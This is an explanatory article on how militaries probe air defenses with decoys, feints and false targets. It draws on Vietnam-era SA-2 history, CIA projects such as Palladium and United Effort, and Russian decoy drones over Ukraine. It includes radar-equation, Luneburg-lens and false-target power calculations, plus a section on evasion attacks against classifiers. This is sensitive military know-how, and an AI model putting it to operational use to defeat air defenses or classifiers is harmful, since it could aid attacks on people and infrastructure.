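# Probing enemy sensors and air defenses with feints and decoys

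## How an air defense works and what it can reveal

An air defense is the set of radars, guns, missiles, fighter aircraft and command posts that a country uses to keep hostile aircraft out of its airspace. Much of it stays hidden until something flies at it. A radar that is off emits nothing, and a missile on its launcher doesn't reveal how its crew will steer it. Armed forces therefore probe enemy sensors and defenses by trying to provoke a reaction and observing it. They can use a decoy, which is an object built to pass for a real target, or a false target, which is a radar echo created electronically with no object behind it. They can also use a feint, in which a real force moves as if to attack but does not.

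On 13 February 1966, during the Vietnam War, the US Air Force sent a Ryan 147E drone into North Vietnam to record the signal from an SA-2 missile's fuze, the device that sets off the warhead close to a target. SA-2s were the Soviet-designed surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) that defended the country. The drone carried a reflector that enlarged its radar echo, and an SA-2 battery fired at it. To do so, the crew had to switch on a radar, and the missile switched on its fuze in flight. Receivers on the drone picked up the fuze's signal and relayed it to an EB-66, a supporting electronic-warfare aircraft, according to The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers*.

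### The steps of an engagement

The SA-2 is a good example because the Americans had to work out how it operated one signal at a time and later declassified much of what they learned. Nalty's official Air Force history, *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, gives the ranges and timings. A full battalion usually had two radars, a fire-control computer, six launchers and 18 missiles.

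An engagement begins when a search radar scans a wide area to find aircraft. The type the North Vietnamese used most, which Western forces called Spoon Rest, could detect an aircraft about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers) away. A search radar has to transmit for as long as its crew wants warning, which gives a listener outside the country time to collect its frequency, pulse rate and bearing. Collecting these details is the everyday work of electronic intelligence (ELINT), which analysts draw from intercepted signals that are not communications, such as radar pulses. Nance (1968) wrote in *Quality ELINT*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, that most of the field consisted of locating radar sites and noting their general characteristics.

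Detection occurs when an echo stands out from the noise on the operator's screen. It produces no additional signal, so an observer has to infer it from what follows, such as a burst of radio traffic, fighters taking off, or another radar coming on. Detection range is among the things an attacker most wants to know. By the summer of 1966, American intelligence in the Pacific credited the North Vietnamese network with finding an F-105 fighter-bomber at 15,000 feet over northeastern Thailand, following it across Laos, and losing it only when the pilot dropped below 3,000 feet.

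The crew tracks targets with a fire-control radar, which follows one or a few precisely enough to guide a missile or gun. The SA-2's fire-control radar, the Fan Song, normally picked up aircraft at about 35 nautical miles. One of its two antennas scanned from side to side for direction and range, and the other scanned up and down for height. It kept scanning after locking on, so the operator could notice other aircraft, but he could fire at only one. When a Fan Song came on, anyone listening for its signal learned that a missile site was active and in which direction it lay. This warning could come very late. On 24 July 1965, an American reconnaissance aircraft intercepted a Fan Song signal and radioed a warning, but seconds later a missile destroyed an F-4C Phantom in the SAM's first appearance over Southeast Asia.

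A radar echo does not show whose aircraft produced it, so the crew needs other evidence to identify the aircraft. Friendly aircraft can carry a transponder, which answers a radio pulse from the ground with a pulse on a different frequency. Both pulses travel through the open air, and hostile forces might exploit the transponder, according to USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), a training text. If an aircraft does not answer, the crew judges it by its speed, height, course and echo size, so a decoy has to imitate those features.

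The decision to fire is the hardest step to intercept. Orders between a command post and a battery may go by radio or by wire, and a distant listener can pick up only the radio. The rules behind the orders produce no signal, so an observer must infer them from many encounters by noting which approaches drew fire, at what distance and after what delay. An SA-2 crew needed about 75 seconds to acquire a target, lock on and launch, and 30 to 40 seconds to do the same for another target. An observer with a receiver and a clock could have approximated both figures. In *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, another article for the CIA, Soohoo suggested automatically logging the activity of chosen radars to establish how their crews operated and perhaps the doctrine they followed.

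Some 30 to 40 seconds before launching a missile, Fan Song operators doubled the radar's pulse rate to sharpen its image, and warning receivers in American aircraft could detect the change. In clear air, the pilots could also see the missile climbing.

During guidance, the missile and the ground exchanged signals continuously. A beacon on the missile let the ground computer track it along with the target, and a separate dish sent steering commands on another frequency, starting within four seconds of launch. When the missile was about 1,000 feet from the calculated meeting point, a command from the ground armed the warhead, and the fuze, a small radar, detonated it. Soohoo ranked the fuze and the beacon as the prime intelligence targets for designing countermeasures. Their signals were also among the hardest to intercept, because a missile transmits at low power and hardly ever flies in peacetime.

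North Vietnamese crews learned to skip parts of this sequence. Col. Morris Shiver, who commanded an American electronic-warfare squadron, described batteries that kept the Fan Song warmed up without sending power to its antennas while other radars tracked the aircraft. Once the aircraft came within missile range, the operators immediately began transmitting at the high pulse rate. The telltale doubling never occurred, so an attacker who waited for it would have reacted too late. From 1968, an optical sight let some crews track by eye, leaving only two necessary emissions, the steering commands and the beacon.

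### Transmission, echo and range

A radar has to transmit because it works by echo. It sends a pulse and times the reflection, allowing 12.4 microseconds for every nautical mile of distance. The pulse weakens as it spreads on the way out, and the echo weakens on the way back.

The training text from USAF Test Pilot School derives the loss in stages. If a transmitter of power $P_t$ radiated equally in all directions, its energy at distance $r$ would cover a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$. An antenna with gain $G_t$ concentrates the power, so an aircraft in the beam meets a power density of $P_t G_t / 4\pi r^2$. The aircraft reflects as though it had an area $\sigma$. This is its radar cross-section: how large the object appears to the radar, in square meters. The reflection spreads over a second sphere, and the receiving antenna, with effective area $A_r$, catches a little of it:

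$$S = \frac{P_t\, G_t\, \sigma\, A_r}{(4\pi)^2\, r^4}$$

Megawatts go out and only microwatts may return. A listener aboard the aircraft, with an antenna of the same area, receives the pulse after a single journey:

$$L = \frac{P_t\, G_t\, A_r}{4\pi\, r^2}$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives $L/S = 4\pi r^2/\sigma$. For an aircraft with a cross-section of one square meter at 50 kilometers, that ratio is about 31 billion. In empty space, a listener in the beam would have to be almost nine million kilometers away, some 23 times the distance to the Moon, for the signal to be as faint as the echo the radar receives. Real listeners often have small antennas, sit outside the main beam and do not know the frequency in advance. The margin is large enough to make up for much of this, and the curve of the Earth often blocks the signal before it becomes too faint to detect.

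The same advantage lets a listener detect much weaker transmitters. Soohoo calculated that a listening post with a four-foot dish, 12 miles from a 2.5-watt missile fuze, would receive a signal about 25 times stronger than it needed. But Soviet crews tested each missile's electronics only about once every six months, and the signal that leaked out might last a few seconds, so the design called for an automatic receiver that could run day and night. Nance, who wrote about measuring radars, described a similar problem, that the targets "may not radiate at the time and in the direction desired." A probe shortens the wait but, unlike passive listening, alerts the enemy crew.

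The radar equation fixes detection range as well. If the receiver needs an echo of at least $S_{min}$, then

$$r_{max} = \left(\frac{P_t\, G_t\, A_r\, \sigma}{(4\pi)^2\, S_{min}}\right)^{1/4}$$

and range grows with the fourth root of radar cross-section. A sixteenfold smaller cross-section halves the range, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A radar that finds a 16-square-meter object at 100 nautical miles finds a one-square-meter object at 50. To cut the range to a tenth, an aircraft designer has to shrink the cross-section ten thousandfold. Decoys exploit the relation in the other direction: a reflector that multiplies a small drone's cross-section by 16 doubles the distance at which the radar picks it up, and the crew sees an echo that could belong to a much larger aircraft.

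The calculated range of a radar assumes free space. Near the ground, reflections open gaps in the coverage of low-frequency radars, and layers of air with different temperature and humidity can bend the beam and extend or shorten its range. The calculated range is therefore only an estimate, and an attacker who needs the actual range at a particular site has to measure it.

### What a decoy raid is for

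An attacker can send decoys to use up the defender's interceptor missiles, distract its crews or learn about its defenses. An SA-2 battalion that has 18 missiles and fires two at every decoy will have none left after the ninth decoy until more arrive.

Both sides in the Second World War used deception to distract air defenses. In the last year of the war, the Allies jammed German early-warning radars to form an electronic screen. A few decoy bombers emerged from it, dropping chaff (strips of material that reflect radar waves) to look like an approaching strike force. The real bombers advanced under their own jamming and chaff. German aircraft had used chaff at Bizerte in September 1943, making fewer than 50 planes look like more than 200 on American and British warning radars, so the Allies spread their fighters too thin.

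A raid is a probe only if the attacker aims to learn from it. A raid meant to exhaust or distract the defense needs only to provoke a reaction, while a probe needs a receiver within range and some way to connect each reaction with whatever provoked it. A decoy that draws no fire has exhausted nothing, but the lack of response may still be informative, although it leaves open whether the radar missed the decoy or the crew recognized it. These purposes can also conflict. When the Air Force sent jamming versions of the EB-66 over North Vietnam, the jamming interfered with the planes' own warning receivers, and a listening version had to monitor the enemy's frequencies from a safe distance. A single raid may still combine learning, exhaustion and distraction, and outsiders often have to infer the mixture, as with Israeli drones over the Bekaa Valley in 1982 and Russian decoys over Ukraine.

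### Classifiers and what an attacker knows about them

Software can do part of the sorting that radar operators have done by eye, usually with a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "bird" or "drone". Developers train the classifier on correctly labeled examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels. It can then label new inputs.

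Suppose a classifier uses only speed and radar cross-section. Every object is then a point on a two-axis chart, and training produces a line, called the decision boundary, that separates "bird" from "drone". More formally, if the model computes a score $s(x)$ for an input $x$ and outputs "drone" whenever the score reaches a threshold $t$, the boundary is the set of inputs for which $s(x) = t$. Practical classifiers may use hundreds of measurements, so nobody can draw the boundary, but it is defined the same way. A missile battery has a decision boundary in a looser sense, even when people make every choice, because it fires at some approaching objects and lets others pass.

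To make the model label a drone as a bird, an attacker looks for a change $\delta$, as small as possible, that brings the score below the threshold, so that $s(x+\delta) < t$. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. The method for finding $\delta$ depends on what the attacker knows.

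In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its structure and parameters. They can calculate the gradient, which is how the score responds to each small change in the input, and change the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They need no contact with the fielded system if they have a copy or a complete description of the model. Getting either for a classified military system would normally require a spy, a leak or captured equipment.

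Query access is the ability to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, without seeing its internals. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can change the input slightly, see whether the score rises or falls, and so estimate the gradient, which they cannot calculate directly. If it returns only a label, they have to search for inputs where the label changes and trace the boundary from there. Vassilev and colleagues call these score-based and decision-based attacks. In both, the main difficulty is keeping the number of queries low.

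In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task as the target, designs a white-box attack on the substitute, and then uses the result on the target. This relies on the two models having similar decision boundaries. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's own outputs, which again requires queries. Otherwise the attacker needs no queries, and the defender has nothing to notice until the attack itself.

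## Provoking a reaction and recording it

To make an air defense react, an attacker must show its crews something that looks worth reacting to. This can be a cheap decoy drone, a faster decoy released from an aircraft, a crewed aircraft making a feint, or a false target. These options differ in cost, how closely they resemble a real attack, and how much the attacker can change between attempts.

### Decoys, feints and false targets

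CEPA (2025), a Washington policy institute, reported that some Ukrainian decoy drones cost only a few thousand dollars, while the long-range strike drones they accompany cost about $200,000. Because decoys cost so little, an attacker can send many of them by different routes and at different heights and compare the reactions. Speed and apparent size are harder to vary, because the engine limits speed and the reflector sets the apparent size before takeoff. An attentive radar crew will soon recognize a decoy that has an echo as large as a bomber's but flies as slowly as a light aircraft.

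An aircraft can release a decoy at the height and speed of a real attacker. The American Lightning Bug jet drones of the Vietnam War, which included the 147E, dropped from under the wing of a DC-130 transport and flew at 500 to 600 knots. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history that draws heavily on declassified documents, describes a version used only as a decoy. North Vietnamese defenses had shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones in late 1965, so the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that paid for the program, asked for 10 drones with enlarged radar echoes. Each was to fly close to a camera drone and split off near the target, so that radar operators would have to choose which echo to follow.

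The decoy cost around $520,000 in 2010 prices, a little over half as much as the low-altitude camera drone that entered production in 1967. The launch aircraft and its crew added to the cost, and a single Lightning Bug mission directly involved almost 30 people. The decoys reportedly worked, but only briefly, because enemy operators soon learned to distinguish them from the camera drones. Each flight gave the operators another chance to study the decoy, so a decoy can become less convincing the more it is used.

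A feint is more realistic than a decoy because the aircraft is real, and the pilot can change course, height and speed on the spot. Wild Weasels, the Air Force crews who hunted SAM sites in Vietnam, could often make a battery shut off its radar just by going through the launch sequence for a Shrike, a radar-homing missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A receiver could record the shutdown.

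But a feint exposes a crew to the weapons it is meant to provoke. The F-4C that fell to the first SAM over North Vietnam in July 1965 cost $2 million. One of its two crewmen apparently died in the crash, and the other spent almost eight years as a prisoner, Nalty writes. Losing a pilot can also cause a diplomatic crisis. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. When China shot down an American drone in November 1964, the news made the front page of the New York Times but caused little controversy. The Americans had sent the drone to exercise the Chinese defenses and learn how they intercepted intruders, according to Ehrhard.

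A transmitter can make a radar display an aircraft where there is none by picking up the radar's pulse and sending back a copy after a chosen delay. A radar pulse takes 12.4 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back, so a copy sent 124 microseconds late appears 10 nautical miles beyond the transmitter. The operator can strengthen the copy to imitate a larger aircraft, change the delay steadily to imitate movement toward or away from the radar, or send several copies to imitate a formation.

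This control makes false targets good measuring tools, and the CIA's Palladium project used them to test Soviet radars. The equipment is also reusable. However, its operator needs to know the radar's frequency and pulse pattern in advance. The copied signal also arrives from the transmitter's direction unless it is strong enough to enter the antenna from the side. A second radar on another frequency, or a soldier with binoculars, will find nothing at the false target's apparent position.

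### How a Luneburg lens enlarges an echo

A small drone made of foam and plywood returns a faint echo. Its builders can enlarge the echo with a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radio waves and needs no power. The ball's refractive index, which describes how much a material slows and bends a wave, falls gradually from the center to the surface. For a ball of radius $a$, the index at distance $r$ from the center is

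$$n(r) = \sqrt{2 - \frac{r^2}{a^2}}$$

so it equals $\sqrt{2}$ at the center and 1, the value for empty space and very nearly that of air, at the surface. Manufacturers usually approximate the gradual change with nested shells of different plastics or foams.

A radar wave that has traveled many kilometers reaches the ball as an almost flat front. The ball's changing refractive index bends the wave until it converges on a single point on the far side. Metal foil there reflects the wave, which spreads back through the ball and leaves as a flat front toward the radar. Because the ball is symmetric in every direction, this works for any radar whose wave enters through the uncovered side and converges on the foil. The drone can turn several degrees and the lens will still return the wave to the radar, whereas a flat metal plate would deflect it elsewhere.

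The lens therefore acts like a flat circular mirror that always faces the radar. The radar cross-section of a flat plate of area $A$, facing a radar of wavelength $\lambda$ squarely, is $4\pi A^2/\lambda^2$. One factor of $A$ appears because a larger plate intercepts more power, and the other because it reflects that power in a narrower beam. Substituting the lens's circular area, $A = \pi a^2$, gives its peak cross-section:

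$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi^3 a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

Take a lens with a radius of 10 centimeters and a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi^3 \times (0.1)^4}{(0.03)^2} \approx 14 \text{ square meters}$$

A solid metal ball of the same size has a cross-section of only about 0.03 square meters, because it scatters the wave in all directions. The lens returns about 440 times as much, which is why its maker covers only part of it with foil. If the bare drone has a cross-section of 0.1 square meters, then by the fourth-root rule, adding the lens lets the radar find it about 3.4 times as far away.

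The radius matters most because the cross-section varies with its fourth power. Halving the radius to 5 centimeters cuts the cross-section sixteenfold, to less than one square meter. The cross-section also shrinks at longer wavelengths. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, the original lens has a cross-section of only about 1.2 square meters, and it is too small to focus the waves of an early-warning radar such as Spoon Rest, which were more than a meter long. A defender with both short- and long-wavelength radars might therefore see a large aircraft on one screen and little or nothing on the other.

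Real lenses also fall short of the formula because their materials absorb some of the wave and their layers only approximate the ideal. Their echo is steadier than that of an aircraft, whose many surfaces make its echo flicker as it turns.

### The Gerbera and the Parodiya

Russia sends two types of cheap decoy over Ukraine alongside its Shahed attack drones, which Iran designed and Russia now builds under the name Geran. The Parodiya, or "parody," has a plywood body and a Luneburg lens partly covered with foil, which makes it look like the much larger Shahed on radar, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Russian armed forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense*. The Gerbera is less well made, mostly of foam plastic with plenty of hot-melt glue and self-tapping screws. Both use civilian electronics. The Gerbera's electronics cost no more than $100 to $200, and its most expensive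 part is the engine.

Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, examined Gerberas that its forces had shot down and estimated that they cost a tenth as much as a Shahed, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*. HUR traced the design to Skywalker Technology, a Chinese model aircraft manufacturer that also makes the fuselages and organizes the supply of kits to Russia. Another Chinese company makes the engine, and a plant at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan, produces the drones.

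HUR also found a jamming-resistant antenna with American and Dutch chips, and a flight controller with parts from several countries. Such an antenna would be hard to afford on a $200 electronics budget, so the lower figure may apply to simpler versions of the drone.

Accounts differ on what the decoys imitate. In CEPA's report, the weapons researcher Roy Gardiner said that the Gerbera's reflectors mimic a Shahed, while Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, said that Russian decoys with Luneburg lenses mimic cruise missiles or other threats. A lens could produce a large enough radar echo for either, but it doesn't change how the drone flies, and a propeller drone can match a Shahed's speed much more easily than a cruise missile's.

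The Gerbera can also carry a warhead, look for air defense positions and record strikes by other drones, according to HUR. *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych, 2026) adds electronic intelligence to these uses and describes a wreck from February 2026 with a mount for a smaller drone that a pilot flies by video. For reconnaissance, a Gerbera needs a camera or a radio receiver and, unless it returns, a radio link to send its findings home. The parts that HUR listed are for navigation, flight control and propulsion, and a radar crew cannot tell from the echo what else the drone carries. Even an empty Gerbera can serve as a probe if a receiver elsewhere records the reaction.

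### Reading a radar signal

Listeners can sometimes intercept signals without provoking them. Kroger recounts in *ELINT* that the British intercepted, analyzed and countered an electronic aid that German bombers used to find their targets at night during the Battle of Britain. But an air defense crew can stay silent until it has a reason to transmit, so the listener has to be ready when the stimulus arrives.

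The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, divides ELINT into two branches. Technical ELINT describes a signal's structure, how its transmitter can operate and which weapon the transmitter belongs to. Operational ELINT locates particular transmitters and compiles them into an electronic order of battle, essentially a map of which radars are where.

The attacker usually measures frequency first, to learn which band a jammer must cover. Frequencies can change during a war. In 1972, American receivers over North Vietnam picked up an unfamiliar signal, which analysts named Teamwork, from radars at missile sites. The Americans had been heavily jamming the usual bands, and the North Vietnamese had modified their equipment to use a higher one. Nalty writes that American electronic warfare officers responded with a jammer designed mainly for use against fighter radars.

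Pulse width is how long each burst of transmission lasts. A simple one-microsecond pulse is 300 meters long in the air, and echoes from two aircraft less than about 150 meters apart along the beam will overlap. A listener who measures the width therefore learns how finely the radar can separate targets. (Some radars vary the frequency within a long pulse to sharpen their picture, so the listener has to record what happens inside the pulse as well.)

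The pulse rate limits how far the radar can measure distance without confusion, since an echo should return before the next pulse leaves. The limit is 150 kilometers at 1,000 pulses a second and 75 kilometers at 2,000. A crew that doubles the rate gives up distant coverage to get more frequent echoes from something nearby, which is why it was a useful warning when Fan Song operators did so.

Scan is the pattern in which the antenna sweeps. The receiver picks up a burst each time the beam passes over it, and the interval between bursts shows how often the radar crew gets an update on any one aircraft. An unbroken stream of pulses usually means the antenna has stopped searching and is pointing at the receiver. Fan Song was an exception because its antennas kept scanning after it locked on.

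Power is the hardest of these to measure. An aircraft records how much power crosses each square meter at its own position, then multiplies by $4\pi r^2$, where $r$ is its distance from the radar, to find how strongly the radar is transmitting in that direction. Errors come from uncertainty about the aircraft's position and from the receiving antenna, whose sensitivity changes as the aircraft rolls and turns. In the 1950s, estimates based largely on photographs put the power of a new Soviet early-warning radar, Bar Lock, at up to 5 megawatts for each of its five transmitters. In 1958 the CIA put measuring equipment in a C-119 transport and flew it through the air corridors to Berlin, where it could easily receive the signal. The results were crude but indicated somewhat less than one megawatt per transmitter, which other sources later confirmed, according to Nance. All else being equal, overestimating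 a radar's power fivefold inflates its calculated range by about half.

GlobalSpec's textbook chapter *ELINT* separates observed data from assessed data, which are an analyst's best estimate of how the whole system performs. A signal's frequency is observed, but the range at which a crew will open fire is assessed, even if the analyst bases it on a hundred observations.

### Locating the transmitter

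A receiver with a directional antenna can measure the bearing from which a signal arrives. One bearing gives only a line on the map, but a second receiver at a different place gives another line, and the transmitter lies where the two cross. A single aircraft can also locate a radar by taking several bearings as it flies, as long as the radar stays on and does not move. An error of one degree shifts the line by about 1.7 kilometers at a distance of 100 kilometers, and by more at greater distances. The position becomes much less certain when the lines cross at a shallow angle.

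Arrival times offer another way. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, $c$, so a pulse reaches the nearer of two receivers first. If the receivers stand at $r_1$ and $r_2$ and record the pulse at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the transmitter's position $x$ must satisfy

$$|x - r_1| - |x - r_2| = c\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

The points that satisfy this equation form a hyperbola. A third receiver supplies a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. If they cross twice, a rough bearing can show which point is right. The observer needs only the differences between the pulse's arrival times, not the time it left the radar.

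The receivers need closely matched clocks, because a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 meters. They must also compare the same pulse. But the method can work on a very short transmission. If a crew switches its radar on for two seconds, a single aircraft may not have time to take bearings from different places, but three well-placed receivers would have 2,000 pulses to compare at a rate of 1,000 pulses a second.

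### Linking a reaction to its cause

An observer can tell from recorded signals how a defense reacted only if he also knows what the probe was doing at each moment. He needs the decoy's position when the search radar first swept over it, when the fire-control radar came on and when the missile left the ground. A Lightning Bug drone flying at 500 knots covered more than 10 nautical miles in the 75 seconds an SA-2 crew needed to prepare a launch. An observer who noted the drone's position only when the missile launched would be wrong by that distance about where it was when the crew began preparing.

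Knowing the drone's position was difficult in the 1960s. The Lightning Bug's navigation system typically drifted by 3 percent of the distance flown, or six miles after a 200-mile approach. Ehrhard discusses this error because it made drones miss the places they were supposed to photograph, but it would also spoil any measurement of the range at which a battery reacted. The observer would have to track the drone independently, for instance with his own radar.

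Missile launches and radio traffic help an observer fill in the steps between signals. A launch shows that the crew judged the object to be a threat worth a missile. If a short radio message passes between the battery and a higher headquarters before every launch, the observer could guess that the crew needs permission to fire, even if he cannot read the message. The delay before launch would then give him a rough idea of how long permission takes. He would want to see the same sequence several times, since the crew might have been tired or distracted during any one engagement.

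The provocation can also come from someone else's operation. In the See Top project, the CIA flew a C-97 over the Gulf of Tonkin to measure Fan Song's antenna pattern while American strikes on the Hanoi-Haiphong area kept the radar crews busy. According to Nance, engineers used the results to develop guidance for missiles that home on radars. They didn't need to know which aircraft had caused a crew to transmit. A study of the crew's decisions would have required that information, which is hard to get during a large raid.

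### United Effort

The flight of 13 February 1966 was part of a program code-named United Effort, which grew out of an earlier plan for Cuba. In 1962, the CIA wanted to record the signals that an SA-2 missile exchanged with the ground and those that armed and detonated its warhead. A drone could wait for the missile in place of a crewed aircraft and, since it was unlikely to survive, transmit the signals to a ship or aircraft at a safe distance. The drone, the 147D, was ready by December 1962. According to Ehrhard, the Soviets had stopped firing SA-2s from Cuba by then.

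Strategic Air Command, which flew the drones, revived the plan after SA-2s appeared in North Vietnam. It sent two 147Ds and three newer 147Es to Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam, and stationed RB-47 relay aircraft in the Philippines. Each drone carried a receiver for the fuze signal and a traveling-wave tube, which amplified the Fan Song's pulses and sent them back. The Americans had tuned the tube so that the echo matched a U-2's, a target the North Vietnamese had good reason to shoot at. Unlike a Luneburg lens, the tube needed power and could break down.

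According to The National Interest, none of the first five flights captured the fuze signal. On 20 August 1965, gunfire brought down the first 147D before any missile battery engaged it. Gunfire also brought down the second on 31 August, but the RB-47 had malfunctioned that day and could not have received the data anyway. On 16 October, the first 147E lost its sensors and the traveling-wave tube that amplified its radar echo 20 seconds after launch. It flew a loop through North Vietnamese airspace, drew no missiles and parachuted to a safe recovery. Dale Weaver, who worked for the drone's manufacturer, thought its echo had been too small without the amplifier for the crews to consider it worth firing a missile at.

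The next two flights, on 20 October and 6 November, did provoke SA-2 batteries, and the drones relayed some of their signals before being destroyed. One drone also photographed a missile seconds before it exploded, but neither drone captured the fuze's signal. Only one drone remained, and Robert Schwanhausser, who managed the manufacturer's drone work, found that its electronics were overheating. Strategic Air Command sent it back to the United States for repairs and upgrades.

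That drone made the sixth flight, on 13 February. It sent the EB-66 the missile's fuze and guidance signals and a measurement of the overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure from the explosion. Engineers could use the pressure reading to judge how the warhead would damage an aircraft. Eugene Fubini, an assistant secretary of defense, called the mission "the most significant contribution to electronic reconnaissance in the last 20 years." The count of six flights comes from The National Interest, a magazine, not an official history. Ehrhard's scholarly account confirms the date of the last flight, the relay aircraft and the data that the drone collected.

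Ehrhard writes that the recordings let American engineers build jammers against the missile. Soohoo had explained that if engineers knew how the fuze worked, they could make the warhead explode at a harmless distance. If they could jam the missile's beacon, the computer on the ground would lose track of the missile and steer it wrongly.

According to The National Interest, the flight led to the AN/APR-26, a warning receiver that Applied Technology first installed in Navy fighters three months later. It used lights, a small screen and an alarm to tell a pilot what kind of radar was illuminating him, from which direction and how strongly. HistoryNet mentions both warning equipment and countermeasures, which is compatible with this account. The guidance signal would have been more useful for warning than the fuze signal, because a missile at almost four times the speed of sound covers its last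 1,000 feet in about a quarter of a second. To meet high demand for the receiver, Applied Technology added 1,200 employees to its original 200 and produced 250 sets a month through 1966 and 1967.

Later in 1966, the Americans flew another drone over North Vietnam to test a new Navy defensive pod. The drone drew more than 10 missiles before one brought it down, which Ehrhard takes as confirmation that the pod could deceive the SA-2. The result is encouraging but rests on a single drone. Without an unprotected drone flying the same route, nobody could say how many of those missiles would have missed anyway.

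### When a probe teaches nothing, or the wrong thing

Sometimes a crew doesn't react. The broken drone flown on 16 October 1965 drew no reaction, and the Americans could explain this only because they knew that its amplifier had failed. If they had believed the amplifier was working, they might have concluded that the sites on the drone's route were empty, that the radars had missed it or that the crews had recognized it as a decoy. The crews might also have been under orders not to transmit, a practice called emission control.

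Repeating the probe helps if the silence is accidental, but much less if the crew is deliberately holding back. American listening satellites of the 1960s faced a similar problem, because radars were often switched off when the satellites passed overhead. According to The Space Review, a newer type that lasted nine months or more in orbit, instead of a few days, had many more chances to catch a radar transmitting.

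In other cases, the wrong part of the defense reacts. In August 1965, gunners shot down drones that carried instruments for recording missiles. Defenders can also stage a reaction. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how SAM operators in Vietnam learned to send false launch signals to fool the Wild Weasels. After optical sights arrived, one site could transmit with its Fan Song radar to attract the Americans' attention while another tracked them by eye and fired from an unexpected direction. An observer who attributed the signal and the missile to the same battery would link the missile to the wrong radar and get the launcher's location wrong.

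A crew can also react in ways the receivers cannot detect. Orders can travel by wire, and another radar can track the aircraft while the Fan Song does not transmit. Some SAM crews fired a missile in the general direction of an aircraft and waited until the last moment to switch on the tracking radar and correct the missile's course. A receiver tuned to that radar would detect it only after the crew had found its target, judged it hostile and fired.

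## Measuring what a radar can see

In the late 1950s, the CIA began developing the Oxcart, a reconnaissance aircraft that would replace the U-2 and fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound. Its designers also wanted its radar echo to be too faint for Soviet crews to notice, so they gave it sharp edges, tilted its rudders inward and used as much radar-absorbing material as they could. But nobody knew how faint the echo had to be. Gene Poteat writes in his 1999 memoir, *Engineering in the CIA*, that this depended on how good the Soviet radars were, and the agency had almost no hard information about them. Poteat, an engineer formerly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the CIA group that found out with a probe called Project Palladium.

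Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, writes that after the U-2 affair, Eisenhower refused to let the Oxcart fly over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove it would be invisible to Soviet radar. The designers also had to trade flight performance for stealth. Clarence Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, writes that the designers needed far more precise data than routine ELINT could provide.

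### What listening could not supply

The radar equation shows which information was missing. Rearranged for an aircraft designer, it gives the largest radar cross-section that escapes detection at distance $r$:

$$\sigma_{max} = \frac{(4\pi)^2\, S_{min}\, r^4}{P_t\, G_t\, A_r}$$

The CIA could measure or estimate everything in the denominator from outside the Soviet Union. Aircraft in the Berlin air corridors and along the Soviet border measured the radars' power $P_t$ and how their antennas concentrated it, $G_t$. $A_r$ depends on the antenna's size, which Poteat's group could estimate from close-up photographs of a Tall King, a powerful new early-warning radar, on a small brick base in East Germany. To work out the photographs' scale, they asked the agency's clandestine service to steal a brick from the factory that had made the base. The service thought ELINT was worthless, so the engineers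 let it believe that the brick was for hiding messages.

To find the radars, Poteat's colleagues attached receivers to a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey and pointed it at the Moon, which reflected Tall King signals from far beyond the horizon. As the Earth and Moon moved, the radar sites came into view one at a time. There were a great many, and they covered most of the Soviet Union.

The remaining term, $S_{min}$, is the weakest echo that the receiver and its operator can pick out. A distant listener cannot measure how sensitive a receiver is or how well its operator reads the screen. A CIA article, *ELINT A Scientific System*, claimed that by intercepting a radar's pulses "we can learn all about it," but the properties it listed (the pulses' frequency, length and shape, and the antenna pattern) describe only the transmitter. The largest cross-section an aircraft can have without being detected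 is proportional to $S_{min}$, so if the true value is a tenth of the designer's estimate, the cross-section has to be a tenth of the planned size.

The Americans wanted to know whether the Tall King radar could measure an aircraft's height as well as its direction and distance. An RB-47 flying over the Sea of Japan suddenly descended 5,000 feet and then climbed back. An NSA monitoring site confirmed that the Soviets had noticed and reported the change. Poteat concluded that the Tall King could measure height, although this assumes that no other radar had supplied the information.

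### A ghost of adjustable size

Palladium applied the same method to echo size. Its equipment sent each radar pulse back through a variable delay line, and every microsecond of delay moved the ghost aircraft 150 meters farther from the radar. To imitate an Oxcart flying straight at the radar at Mach 3.3, or roughly 970 meters per second, the equipment would have to shorten the delay by about 6.5 microseconds every second.

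The strength of the returned signal set the ghost's apparent size. Suppose the equipment is at distance $R$ from the radar and the ghost is to appear at distance $r$ in the same direction. The returned signal has to reach the radar as strongly as an echo from a real aircraft of cross-section $\sigma$. Equating the two gives the power $E$ that the equipment must send toward the radar, counting its own antenna's gain:

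$$E = \frac{P_t\, G_t\, \sigma\, R^2}{4\pi\, r^4}$$

Against a one-megawatt radar whose antenna concentrates its power a thousandfold, a transmitter 50 kilometers away needs only two milliwatts to imitate an aircraft with a radar cross-section of one square meter at 100 kilometers. The signal must strengthen as the false aircraft approaches, and at half the distance it has to be 16 times as strong.

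The equation also shows why Poteat wanted accurate measurements of the radar first. An operator who sets $E$ from a fivefold overestimate of the radar's power will create a ghost five times too large. With good measurements, Poteat writes, the team could simulate any aircraft, from invisible to a large blip, flying any path at any speed and height.

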